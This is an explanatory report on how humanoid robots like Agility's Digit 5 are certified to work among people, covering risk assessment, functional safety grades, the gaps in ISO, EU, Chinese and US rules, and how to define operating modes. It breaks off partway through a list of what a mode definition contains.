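# Certifying humanoid and other autonomous robots that work among people: operating modes, verification and testing

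## What it means to certify a robot

Certifying a robot means examining it against written requirements and signing the result. The practice is decades old and fairly settled for factory arms, which stand inside a fence and stop when someone opens the gate. Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people so they can work in places laid out for people, fit that practice badly. Those with legs are dynamically stable, meaning they need powered, active control to stay upright, and much of their commercial appeal depends on working outside a fence.

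On 15 September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics announced Digit 5, a humanoid that it says can work near people without barriers. According to the company's release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026), the robot uses "proprietary AI algorithms and multiple sensor technologies" to watch for people, and avoids them, stops or sits down in response. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the robot is nearly six feet tall, weighs 284 pounds (129 kg) and lifts 50 pounds (23 kg), and that an independent safety controller backs up the AI. Agility plans to give some customers early access in mid-2027 and to release the robot more widely late that year. In October the company brought in a supplier, FORT Robotics, to add another layer of protection. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just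 One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and systems that monitor areas beyond the range of Digit's own sensors.

Earlier versions of Digit had to stay behind barriers. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an account from shortly before the launch, explains that even after engineers had added an onboard safety computer and a controlled stop, this was "still not enough to guarantee the safety of people" nearby. The barriers limit sales because, as an Agility executive complains in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. The same article reports that the company operates in nine customer facilities, with more than 65,000 hours of operation and about $300 million in multiyear orders. Those hours are weak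 evidence that the new robot can work safely alongside people, because they come from older designs working apart from them.

No outside body appears to have certified Digit 5 for barrier-free work. In June NVIDIA (2026), which supplies the computer that runs the robot's human detection, announced that it and Agility would check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity in an NVIDIA laboratory "before final third-party certification". The launch coverage mentions no certificate. Agility calls the new ability "cooperative safety", meaning that the robot and people share a space at a safe distance. In a talk covered by Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, contrasted this with "collaborative" safety, where the two may handle the same object at the same time. Wise said that no cooperatively safe humanoid existed at that point. Agility now claims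 to have built one, but so far there is only the company's word for it.

### Who puts their name to what

A certificate is a statement that a given product, in a given use, meets the requirements of a given document. A claim that a robot is "certified safe" means very little if it omits the product version, the use or the document, because there is little left to check. If the maker changes the software, or the buyer lets visitors into the aisle where the robot works, the robot or its use may no longer match what the issuer examined.

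The simplest route is self-declaration, in which the maker assesses its own product and signs a statement that it complies. *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, a product page from Agility Robotics, makes a weaker claim of this kind by listing six standards with which the company says it built Digit to comply. Self-declaration is a normal way to bring ordinary machinery to market, and it gives some assurance because the maker knows the machine best and can face legal consequences for a false statement. But a buyer sees only the conclusion, not the tests or the margin by which the machine passed them.

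In third-party certification, an independent body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions examines the design documents, tests samples and issues the certificate. The maker usually pays, so a separate accreditation organisation checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. NVIDIA's laboratory is accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation board, and six certification bodies recognise it as part of their process, but it belongs to the company that sells the computer being inspected. Its stated job is to prepare products for certification by others.

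Under type approval, a public authority examines a representative example of a design, often with help from a test laboratory, and then lets the maker sell copies as long as production matches the approved type. European countries approve cars this way. The method suits products that are finished when they leave the factory, so it is a poor match for a robot that downloads new skills.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The maker or operator writes it, and an independent assessor or regulator looks for flaws in it. For Digit 5, the top claim might be that the robot will not seriously injure workers while it carries totes (plastic bins) in a particular warehouse. That claim would rest on narrower ones, such as that the robot detects people in time and can stop without falling, and those would rest in turn on test results.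 Nuclear and railway engineers have long used safety cases. They are attractive for humanoids because the argument can address hazards that no standard covers yet. However, the quality of a safety case depends heavily on the assessor, because a hazard that the writer never thought of leaves no visible gap in the argument.

Digit's best-known approval is narrower than any of these. In November 2025 Agility announced that an earlier Digit had passed a field inspection at one e-commerce customer's site, carried out by a private test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* says such audits check for mechanical, electric-shock and interaction hazards on site. The company concedes that they are site-specific but still calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset". That is too strong, because OSHA recognised only the laboratory, and the laboratory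 passed only an installation. Agility's deployed robots also all worked in fenced cells at the time, so the approval does not carry over to a different model in an open aisle.

### A risk assessment, step by step

Whichever route a maker takes, the work starts with a risk assessment. ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machine design, sets the order of the steps. Suppose a humanoid as heavy as Digit 5 carries a 23 kg tote past a worker in a warehouse aisle.

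The assessor begins with the *intended use*, which here is moving totes of up to 23 kg from shelf to conveyor on dry, level concrete, in an aisle where trained staff walk by but never handle the robot. The assessor then considers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which covers things the designer did not intend but people will predictably do. For example, a worker may see the tote slipping and grab it, or somebody in a hurry may squeeze between the robot and the conveyor. This step exists because the maker cannot dismiss such actions as the worker's fault.

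*Hazards* are potential sources of harm. In this aisle they include a collision, fingers caught between arm and tote, a dropped tote, and the robot toppling over. For each hazard, the assessor makes a *risk estimate* from the severity of the possible harm and its likelihood. Likelihood depends on how often people come near, how often the dangerous event happens, and whether a person could get out of the way. If the robot fell while carrying a load, the combined weight of about 152 kg could cripple or kill someone underneath. Workers pass many times a shift, and a person right beside the robot has perhaps a second to move. Even if falls are rare, an assessor would struggle to call this risk acceptable.

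*Risk reduction* follows a fixed order of preference. Designers first try to remove the hazard itself, for instance by routing the robot down an aisle that people do not use or by cutting its weight. They then add safeguards against the remaining risks, such as a barrier or a function that detects the worker and makes the robot stop or sit. Warnings, floor markings and training come last, and designers may not use them in place of a safeguard they could reasonably have fitted.

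The risk that remains is the *residual risk*. The maker has to disclose it to the buyer, who then needs an assessment of the actual site. The procedure also has to be repeated, because protective measures bring hazards of their own. For example, people can trip over a robot that sits down in an aisle. Agility had a more serious problem when it gave an early Digit an external safety controller. The robot fell if communication between the two broke down, which the company says created "new risks not previously accounted for".

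### Functional safety and its grades

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system detecting a danger and reacting correctly. A fence protects people whether or not any software works, but a robot that must stop when it detects a worker relies on a chain of sensor, computer and motor control working at the right moment. Engineers call each such chain a safety function. They grade the function, so "a PL d robot" loosely means a robot with certain safety functions at that grade.

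Two scales are in use. The performance level, or PL, runs from a (lowest) to e and comes from ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems. The safety integrity level, or SIL, runs from 1 upward and comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics. Both express reliability partly through PFH, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, where "dangerous" means that the function would not work if someone needed it. The bands that matter most for robots coincide:

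| Grade | PFH | Average time between dangerous failures, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| PL d, SIL 2 | from 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years |
| PL e, SIL 3 | from 10⁻⁸ to just under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The risk assessment determines which grade a function needs. ISO 13849 offers a decision tree based on whether the possible injury is serious, whether people are exposed often, and whether they can avoid the harm. The toppling humanoid requires PL e because the injury could be serious, people are exposed often, and they can hardly avoid the harm. A slow approach that a worker can see coming and step away from requires only PL d, because the harm is avoidable even though the other two answers are the same.

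A dangerous failure that one robot would have once in centuries happens much more often across a large fleet. Five hundred robots working the 20-hour day that Agility advertises would accumulate 3.65 million hours a year. At the weak end of PL d, the fleet would average between three and four dangerous failures of a given safety function a year. At the weak end of PL e, it would average roughly one every three years. Not every failure would injure someone, because a person would also have to be in the way before anyone noticed the fault.

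The 65,000 operating hours are too few to show that a safety function meets PL d. Even if one had run for all of them without a dangerous failure (Agility does not claim this), we could be 95% confident only that its dangerous failure rate was below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, a bound about 46 times the PL d limit. Showing PL d from experience alone would take around three million failure-free hours. Engineers therefore calculate PFH from the known failure rates of parts, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that the system can detect in itself.

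### When nothing breaks and the robot is still wrong

PFH covers random hardware failures, such as a cracked cable, a stuck relay or a memory chip that corrupts a value. Standards address design and software errors separately, by prescribing how engineers specify, write and review the system. Neither method works well for a machine that does the wrong thing while operating exactly as designed.

Suppose a camera on the humanoid loses its signal. The safety controller detects the fault and stops the robot, which is what functional safety is meant to achieve. Now suppose the camera and computer are working, but the detection network does not recognise a worker crouching behind a stack of totes. The robot walks on, and its calculated PFH is unchanged because no component has failed. Carmakers call this second problem the *safety of the intended functionality*. Duplicating the hardware, the usual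 remedy for the first problem, does almost nothing here, because two computers running the same network will miss the same worker.

By a rough calculation, if a robot meets people ten times an hour and every missed detection is dangerous, its detector must miss fewer than one encounter in ten million to stay under the PL d ceiling of one dangerous miss per million hours. Adding a second sensor of a different kind can allow each sensor to miss more often, but only if the two do not miss the same people. Agility Robotics wants makers to measure how well their AI models perform, including how reliably the models detect their own failures, and to keep monitoring robots in service for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The launch coverage of Digit 5 does not include a miss rate.

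The gap also limits what component certificates can show. NVIDIA lists TÜV Rheinland inspections of its robot computer, operating software and sensor link for "functional safety certification readiness". Good results would remove one source of doubt about Digit 5, but they would not show whether the detector that Agility runs on that computer finds crouching people, or whether the legs can stop 129 kg in time.

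### Why humanoids are harder

A study group at the engineering association IEEE collected data on more than 160 humanoid models. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives their average height as 163 cm and average weight as 66 kg. Digit 5 weighs nearly twice that. A legged robot can trip or lose its balance, and after a catastrophic failure it is likely to fall on whatever is beneath it. Most existing robot standards do not account for this, because they assume a machine that can stand still without actively balancing. A humanoid that falls over can also hit someone it was not touching, so the comparison that makers like to draw with collaborative robot arms does not hold. Those arms may work near people because they limit the force of any contact.

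Wheeled mobile robots already share warehouse floors with people, but they are a limited precedent for humanoids. According to Wise, as reported by Tech Briefs, these vehicles stay safe by touching nothing. They monitor their distance from people and stop when someone comes too close. A humanoid has to pick things up, so its safety function must distinguish the tote it should grasp from the arm of a worker reaching for the same tote, which a simple distance limit cannot do.

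The range of tasks also complicates certification, because a risk assessment starts with the intended use, which is hard to define for a general-purpose robot. Digit 4 was known mainly for stacking bins. Agility offers Digit 5 for loading equipment, sorting parts, sequencing and inspection, with a choice of paddle, pincher, claw or five-fingered hand. Each combination of task and hand changes what the robot can drop, crush or pull over, so an assessor either assesses each one or approves a short list and forbids the rest.

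Learned policies, controllers whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules, make the assessor's job harder still. Agility trained Digit's whole-body controller in simulation, as described in NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*. An assessor cannot read such a controller as a set of written rules and ask what happens at the limits of each one, and good behaviour in a thousand tested situations is only limited evidence of how it will behave in the next. Research has not filled this gap. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

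Certification also depends on who will be near the robot. Agility says it began in factories and warehouses because it could make assumptions about who would be there and check them. It expects to need better technology and much more evidence in a shop or a home. Prather and Keller go further and want an accepted safety standard in place before any humanoid works around the public or untrained people. They name toddlers and the elderly among those a robot could fall on. Warning labels and training, the last tool of risk reduction, will not keep a toddler out of the robot's way.

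## Finding the standards and laws that apply

To find out which documents apply, a maker must first decide where the robot will work. Committees write robot standards for particular settings, and the machine's shape hardly matters, so a humanoid that moves totes in a warehouse comes under different rules from an identical one that folds laundry in a flat. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a French compliance guide, advises buyers to establish where the robot will work, what it will do, who will be nearby and what the conditions will be before they talk to a manufacturer.

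A law such as the EU's Machinery Regulation sets broad duties that every maker must meet before selling a product. A standard is a technical document agreed by a committee, and following it is normally voluntary. Makers follow standards anyway, because regulators, insurers and customers treat compliance as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. In the EU, once the European Commission lists a standard as *harmonised*, a product built to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

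Some standards, such as ISO 12100 on risk assessment and ISO 13849 on control systems, apply to nearly every machine. Others, known as *type-C* standards, add detailed requirements for one kind of machine, such as a press or a driverless truck. No published type-C standard covers walking humanoids, so a maker has to assemble its case for certification from the documents below.

| Document | Covers | Leaves out | Status, December 2026 |
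|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robot arms and their installation | Hazards of moving around; non-industrial use | Published |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must balance | Published |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots (US) | Homes and public places | All three parts published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Homes, public places, military use, purely operator-steered robots | Draft; at committee stage in June |
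| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Industrial, medical and military robots; toys | In force |
| ISO 13482, revision | Service robots in homes and businesses | Industrial and medical use | Final draft; unpublished in September |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots | Industrial robots | Published |
| ISO 4448 | Robots on pavements and in other public areas | Private homes | Overview published; series incomplete |
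| EU Machinery Regulation | Nearly all machinery sold in the EU | Detailed technical limits | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, according to risk | Most mechanical hazards | Partly in effect |
| Six Chinese national standards | Humanoid capabilities and simulated tests | Binding safety duties | Approved; effective 1 April 2027 |

### Workplaces

Factories and warehouses have the most complete rules, but none fully covers a humanoid. ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 deals with the robot and Part 2 with the application, meaning the robot together with the tools and safeguards for a particular job. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the new edition states functional safety requirements that makers previously had to infer, sorts robots into classes with their own test methods,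 and adds cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety. It also incorporates a previously separate document on collaborative robots, the source of the usual limits on contact force.

In the comments below that article, someone asked whether a humanoid could count as an industrial robot. Another reader, Akshay Chalana, replied that the old edition of ISO 10218 excluded anything on a mobile platform, while the new one includes such machines but does not address the hazards of their movement. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the formal proposal for a new standard, also states that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility. In practice, ISO 10218 therefore covers a humanoid's arms but not its legs.

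ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks that travel through a workplace, but it excludes robots that balance actively. A maker cannot simply apply the arm standard to the top half of a humanoid and the truck standard to the bottom half, because a biped, unlike a truck, falls over when it loses power.

The American standards series ANSI/A3 R15.08 treats a mobile base and its arm as one machine. Part 1 is for makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install robots for a customer. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reported that the series was completed in September with Part 3, which covers the duties of companies that use the robots. R15.08 is probably the best published match for a humanoid torso on a wheeled base that stays upright without power, but it helps much less with robots that have legs.

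ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It would be the type-C standard for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", the draft's term for dynamic stability. These include bipeds, four-legged robots and machines that balance on wheels. In June 2026 ISO listed the document as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that committee members had begun commenting on the text. A draft for wider enquiry and a vote normally follow, often with a final draft as well, so the requirements could still change a good deal. In September Le Fil Robotique reported that the standard had no publication date. A laboratory can use the draft as a guide, but it cannot certify a robot to the standard until it is published.

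Even when finished, the draft will apply only in an "industrial environment", a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. It will not cover homes, nor will it cover a shop floor that is open to customers, even though employees work on that floor. A note gives military robots as an example of non-industrial use.

It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a humanoid that a remote worker steers around a warehouse with a joystick. It apparently would cover a humanoid that walks by itself while the remote worker guides only its hands, because the exclusion concerns travel. Coverage is less clear for a robot that switches between the two, although "solely" suggests that it stays in scope.

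Some ordinary warehouses would also fall partly outside the draft. It does not cover loads such as acids or molten metal, or hazards from severe conditions. It lists freezer applications as an example of such conditions, so a frozen-food distributor would have to show separately that the robot is safe with cold batteries, stiff joints and ice on the floor. The biggest gap is that the draft is only Part 1, which covers the robot itself. Part 2 is to cover integrating the robot into a particular application, which for a humanoid includes basic matters such as where people walk and what the robot might fall against.

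### Homes and public places

For homes, the standard in force is ISO 13482:2014, on personal care robots. Unlike the truck standard, it allows for robots that touch people as part of their job. It mainly covers hazards to people, but includes pets and property where appropriate. It does not apply to industrial, medical or military robots, toys, or robots that travel faster than 20 km/h (ISO, 2014). Few humanoids exceed that speed, but "personal care" is an awkward description of a robot that greets hotel guests or stacks shelves in a shop.

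The revision replaces that category with service robots for personal and commercial use, and adds information on functional safety. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, but according to Le Fil Robotique it was still unpublished more than a year later. Until it is published, makers have to work with requirements from 2014, when almost no one was trying to sell walking robots for the home.

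Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, has already criticized the revision. In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships*, a May 2026 interview in IEEE Spectrum, Lee accepts that the standard covers hazard identification, risk assessment and intended use. But Lee says it lacks binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for hazards that arise from the way a person and a robot affect each other. For example, an older resident might step back as a robot approaches. If the robot interprets this as an invitation to pass and moves forward, the resident might step back again and fall. A collision test would record no failure because the robot never touched the resident.

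Lee rejects restricting home robots to conditions in which they are demonstrably safe, as factories do, because children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal in homes. On this view, a robot that is safe only around healthy adults in standard rooms is not really a domestic robot. Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk the committee treats as normal, and argues that older adults, often the main intended users, have no systematic representation in the working groups.

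This criticism is easy to overstate, because a companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, does contain test methods for the 2014 edition, including some that apply to every personal care robot. But according to BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-1*, the manufacturer chooses the tests and their parameters from its own risk assessment, and may decide that other tests are acceptable. Two makers could therefore test similar robots in different ways and both claim to follow the standard, which is close to what Lee objects to. The complaint about enforcement is weaker, because ISO cannot enforce its standards. Enforcement is a job for legislators and market authorities. ISO does not appear to have replied publicly.

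ISO 18646-5, another draft, describes ways to measure how well legged service robots walk. The scope published by ISO states that the document is not for verifying or validating safety requirements, though a buyer looking for a safety standard for legs could mistake it for one. A robot that walks fast and efficiently in these tests could still be dangerous when it trips.

Standards cover robots in public places less well than robots in homes. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) identified gaps in the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and called for a new standard. The ISO 4448 series addresses part of the problem by covering how robots should move and behave on pavements and in other shared areas. It grew out of work on transport, with delivery robots as the typical case, so it is more useful for deciding right of way than for designing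 a robot's joints. The North American standard UL 3300 covers service, communication, education and entertainment robots for consumers and businesses. A laboratory can certify a robot against it, but the certificate alone would not answer Lee's questions.

### The European Union

The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. It applies to both home and factory robots. According to Le Fil Robotique, the recent delays to the AI Act do not move this date, so anyone buying a humanoid in 2027 has to plan for the new law. The maker must assess the risks, compile a technical file, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. For most machinery, self-declaration is enough.

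Machine learning is an important exception. Part A of the regulation's first annex lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in to perform safety functions. The maker of either must involve a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The assessor may examine a representative design, inspect an individual machine or approve the maker's whole quality system. The maker has this duty even after following a harmonised standard, which can remove it for some other risky machinery. If the learning system is built into a larger machine, the notified body assesses only that system.

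The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear how many humanoids this covers. A detector that keeps learning after sale clearly qualifies. A detector that engineers trained once with machine learning and then froze does not evolve in the ordinary sense, so its maker could argue that it is exempt. A cautious maker would ask a notified body before relying on that argument.

It can also be unclear which functions of a legged robot are safety functions. Stopping for a person certainly is one. Ordinary walking could be one too, rather than just a matter of performance, because a biped that fails to walk properly may fall on someone. If a learned controller also lowers the robot to the floor when something goes wrong, it is carrying out a protective measure, so it is hard to argue that the controller is unrelated to safety. The rule therefore gives makers a reason to keep learned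 components out of protective functions. For example, a laser scanner and conventional logic can trigger a stop, while a neural network only chooses how to grip a tote. However, a biped still needs a controller that can keep it balanced while it stops.

A notified body also needs something to assess the robot against. The guide that Le Fil Robotique summarises lists five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, all as unpublished. A European project to adopt ISO 25785-1 began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, but the project cannot produce a harmonised standard until the international text is ready. The law will therefore apply before there is an agreed way to show that a walking humanoid meets it. Makers can still sell one legally, but they have to justify each design decision themselves,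 and another assessor may not accept the same justification.

The AI Act adds duties according to what an AI system does. The Council gave final approval this year to amendments that changed the act's timetable, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the duties for standalone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. These systems are used for certain sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the act. The duties for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws start in August 2028. Machinery has its own law and its own rule on machine learning, so makers should check in the amended text how the AI Act and the machinery law divide the requirements.

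Other parts of the act already matter for humanoids. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. An older prohibition bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A warehouse humanoid that inferred boredom from workers' faces would break it. Using the robot's cameras to rate workers' performance would probably be a listed high-risk purpose, with duties from December 2027, even if the robot never came near anyone.

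### China

China is quickly writing standards specifically for humanoids. In October its market regulator approved the first six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms. The standards are recommended, so makers don't have to follow them unless a law or a customer requires it.

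Most of the requirements concern whether the robot works at all. E Lei, who heads standards work at the Beijing centre that led drafting of the motion part, explained them in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报, Beijing Daily, 2026). A robot should update information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. It should walk stably at 1 m/s or more without a load. It should succeed in at least 90% of one-armed attempts to grasp rigid objects, and at least 85% for soft or fragile ones. The suggested top speed near people is 0.5 m/s, about half a strolling pace.

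Lei describes these numbers as a minimum, and they let buyers compare robots whose makers used to measure performance in their own ways. However, they are weak evidence of safety. A robot that makes 100 picks an hour could fail ten of them and still meet the 90% threshold, whereas a safety function at PL d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The two figures measure different things, because most failed picks hurt nobody, so a good grasping score cannot show that a robot will stop reliably.

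In August, China's industry ministry published a draft plan to develop at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. They would cover testing, key technologies, applications and safety governance, as well as unique identifiers for robots and assessments of their social impact, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry also wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply the standards. On 16 November it issued five narrower industry standards on evaluating intelligence, key components and training, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026).

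The most consequential step came on 2 December, when the ministry proposed nine mandatory national standards. The notice, 工业和信息化部's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), is open for comments until 9 December. The standards would cover electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design, among other subjects. The ethics standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency. These are still proposals to begin standards projects, so nobody can comply with them yet. If they go through, China could have binding rules specific to humanoids while other countries still rely on voluntary standards and general machinery law.

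### The United States

No American agency approves the safety of a humanoid before sale. The workplace regulator OSHA supervises employers, not manufacturers, and has no specific standard for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding, and on each employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that could cause death or serious harm. Its inspectors mostly arrive once the machine is in use, often after a complaint or an injury. A voluntary standard can then help to show that the industry knew about the hazard.

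Private testing laboratories provide the closest thing to a check before use. OSHA requires many kinds of electrical equipment used at work to be approved by a recognised laboratory, which can certify a product or inspect one installation, as happened with the earlier Digit. A manufacturer may also pay for a broader assessment against R15.08 or UL 3300. Customers and insurers sometimes insist on one, but that is a commercial demand and can vary by buyer.

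The Consumer Product Safety Commission is the agency responsible for robots in homes. It does not license ordinary consumer products in advance, so a company can start selling a domestic humanoid without its approval. The commission acts mainly after sale, when companies must report dangerous defects and it can seek a recall.

One federal barrier does apply before sale, but its purpose is national security. In July the communications regulator, the FCC, put foreign-made advanced robots on its list of technologies that pose an unacceptable risk. The measure covers humanoids and four-legged robots that can collect detailed information about their surroundings. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) explains that new models on the list cannot get the authorisation generally needed to import or sell them. Exceptions seem possible,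 since Automation World's *ANSCER Robotics Wins Conditional U.S. Approval For Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) reports one for a maker of warehouse robots. The restriction does not address whether a robot might fall on someone, and American-made humanoids face no equivalent federal check for that risk.

Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has asked policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led frameworks that build on existing standards work over binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique points out that the company has a commercial interest in shaping such standards before regulators set them. The request has some merit while the technology changes every year, because a premature law could make a bad test method hard to replace. Relying on voluntary frameworks would also make Lee's question about who sits on the committees more pressing, since those committees would set nearly all the safety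 rules a humanoid has to meet.

### One humanoid, sold for a warehouse and for a flat

Suppose a maker wants to sell a two-legged humanoid robot of average size in Germany in the spring of 2027. The robot walks with a learned controller, and a neural network finds people in its camera images and makes it stop. The maker trained both and then froze them.

For the *warehouse*, the maker starts with the Machinery Regulation and a risk assessment under ISO 12100. It uses ISO 13849 to grade the stopping function, and ISO 10218 for the arms and for the station where the robot loads a conveyor. Because a neural network triggers the stop, the maker should assume it needs a notified body unless it can show that the rule requiring one doesn't cover a frozen network. The warehouse operator must then assess its own site.

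No published standard covers the robot's walk to the conveyor. The maker could borrow ideas from ISO 3691-4 on detecting people and laying out routes, and use the draft of ISO 25785-1 to see what experts are likely to want. But it cannot claim conformity with either, and the notified body would have to judge the maker's own argument about falls. The operator will not have the planned Part 2 on integration to work from. If the operator later opens the aisle to visitors or sends the robot into a cold store, the robot will also be working outside the conditions that the draft covers.

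The same robot shipped to a warehouse in Ohio would need no government safety approval. The maker would probably use R15.08 and ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, and have a laboratory approve the electrical equipment. OSHA would hold the employer responsible for the workers' safety. If the maker built the robot abroad, the FCC's restriction could keep it out of the United States.

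For the *flat*, the Machinery Regulation and the question about the notified body still apply. ISO 10218 and the draft ISO 25785-1 no longer apply because a home is not an industrial environment. The maker uses ISO 13482 instead, in the 2014 edition or the revision if it has appeared by then, and can take tests from ISO/TR 23482-1. It can reuse measurements of the motors and brakes, but it has to redo the risk assessment, since the earlier one assumed trained adults on a level floor. If the robot talks, the AI Act's disclosure rule applies unless it is obvious that the speaker is an AI. In an American flat, the maker could seek certification to UL 3300, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission would normally become involved only if something went wrong.

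The domestic documents do not specify how often the robot may fall or how much harm it may do to a small child underneath it. They largely let the maker decide which residents to test it with, and how many. The flat also has no safety manager. A warehouse operator can mark out a route, keep visitors away and repeat the assessment when the layout changes. A tenant who rearranges the furniture will do none of this, so the maker has to account in advance for homes it will never see.

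## Defining where, with whom and in which modes the robot may operate

The maker of a home humanoid cannot inspect every home, but it can specify the conditions under which the robot may work and build the robot to stop when they no longer hold. The robot's *operating domain* is the full set of approved places, people and conditions. An *operating mode* is a defined state of use within that domain, with its own tasks, limits, and rules for starting and stopping. A laboratory can establish whether the robot keeps its hands below 0.25 m/s whenever an adult is in the room, because a tester can walk in and measure the speed, but it cannot establish that a robot is "safe in the home".

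### Why one approval cannot cover every use

A humanoid that can do 20 chores in 10 kinds of room, among 5 groups of people from trained adults to toddlers, and in 4 kinds of lighting can face 4,000 combinations of conditions. A tester needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the robot fails less than once in a hundred attempts. Repeating this for every combination would take 1.2 million attempts, and the result would still be far too weak for a safety function. If a mode allows only three chores in two kinds of room, with trained adults and good light, six combinations remain, and testing them to the same standard takes 1,800 attempts.

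Testers can sometimes infer one result from another, since a robot that handles plates well probably handles bowls. Such inferences are risky for a robot that has to balance. Prather and Keller point out that a humanoid's behaviour depends heavily on its control algorithm. Without tests of a specific combination of task, robot, environment and inputs, they expect the range of cases to validate to be "at the limits of practicability".

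The types of hazard also vary by setting. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, contrasts warehouses, where stability and safe lifting matter most, with elder care, where physical contact and emotional trust are the main concerns. A good safety record in a warehouse is therefore weak evidence that a robot will be safe in a care home. Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, also favour regulation by context. They cite the US standards institute NIST, which calls an AI system safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Those conditions must be specified before the definition can be applied.

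### Precedents in cars and factories

Developers of self-driving cars deal with this problem by declaring an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. One system's domain might be motorways in dry weather at up to 60 km/h. Outside it, the system must stay off, hand over to a driver or stop the car safely.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes the same approach for AI in general, and objects that most audits of algorithms examine general properties regardless of where the system will operate. It compares the approach to the type approval of aircraft against specific airworthiness requirements. This comparison somewhat understates the difficulty for robots, because an aircraft can measure its speed and altitude directly, whereas a home robot must infer from imperfect sensor data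 that no child is in the room.

Industrial robots have long had operating modes. In *automatic* mode, the arm runs at full speed and people stay outside the fence. In *manual reduced-speed* mode, a technician may stand inside the fence while the arm moves at no more than 0.25 m/s. The arm moves only while the technician holds an enabling switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the arm.

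Collaborative robots added more ways of working. *ANNIE* (2025), a paper on the safety of AI-driven robots, points to the four in ISO/TS 15066. The robot can stand still under monitoring while a person is close, be guided by hand, slow and stop according to its distance from a person, or allow contact while limiting the force.

In a factory, a person usually selects manual or automatic mode with a key. A home robot often has to select its own mode from what its sensors detect, so mode selection becomes a safety function. If the robot relies on a lower speed limit to prevent serious injury, the system that decides when the limit applies needs the same performance level as the system that enforces it.

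### What a mode definition contains

A usable definition has eight parts, each specific enough for a tester to check:

- Tasks the robot may do, including the objects it may handle and their weight.
- Places, with floor, light and temperature where they matter.
- People who may be present, and what they must know beforehand.
- Speed and force limits for the body, the hands and any load.
- Supervision: who watches, from where, and how quickly they can act.
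- An entry test that the robot must pass before the mode begins.
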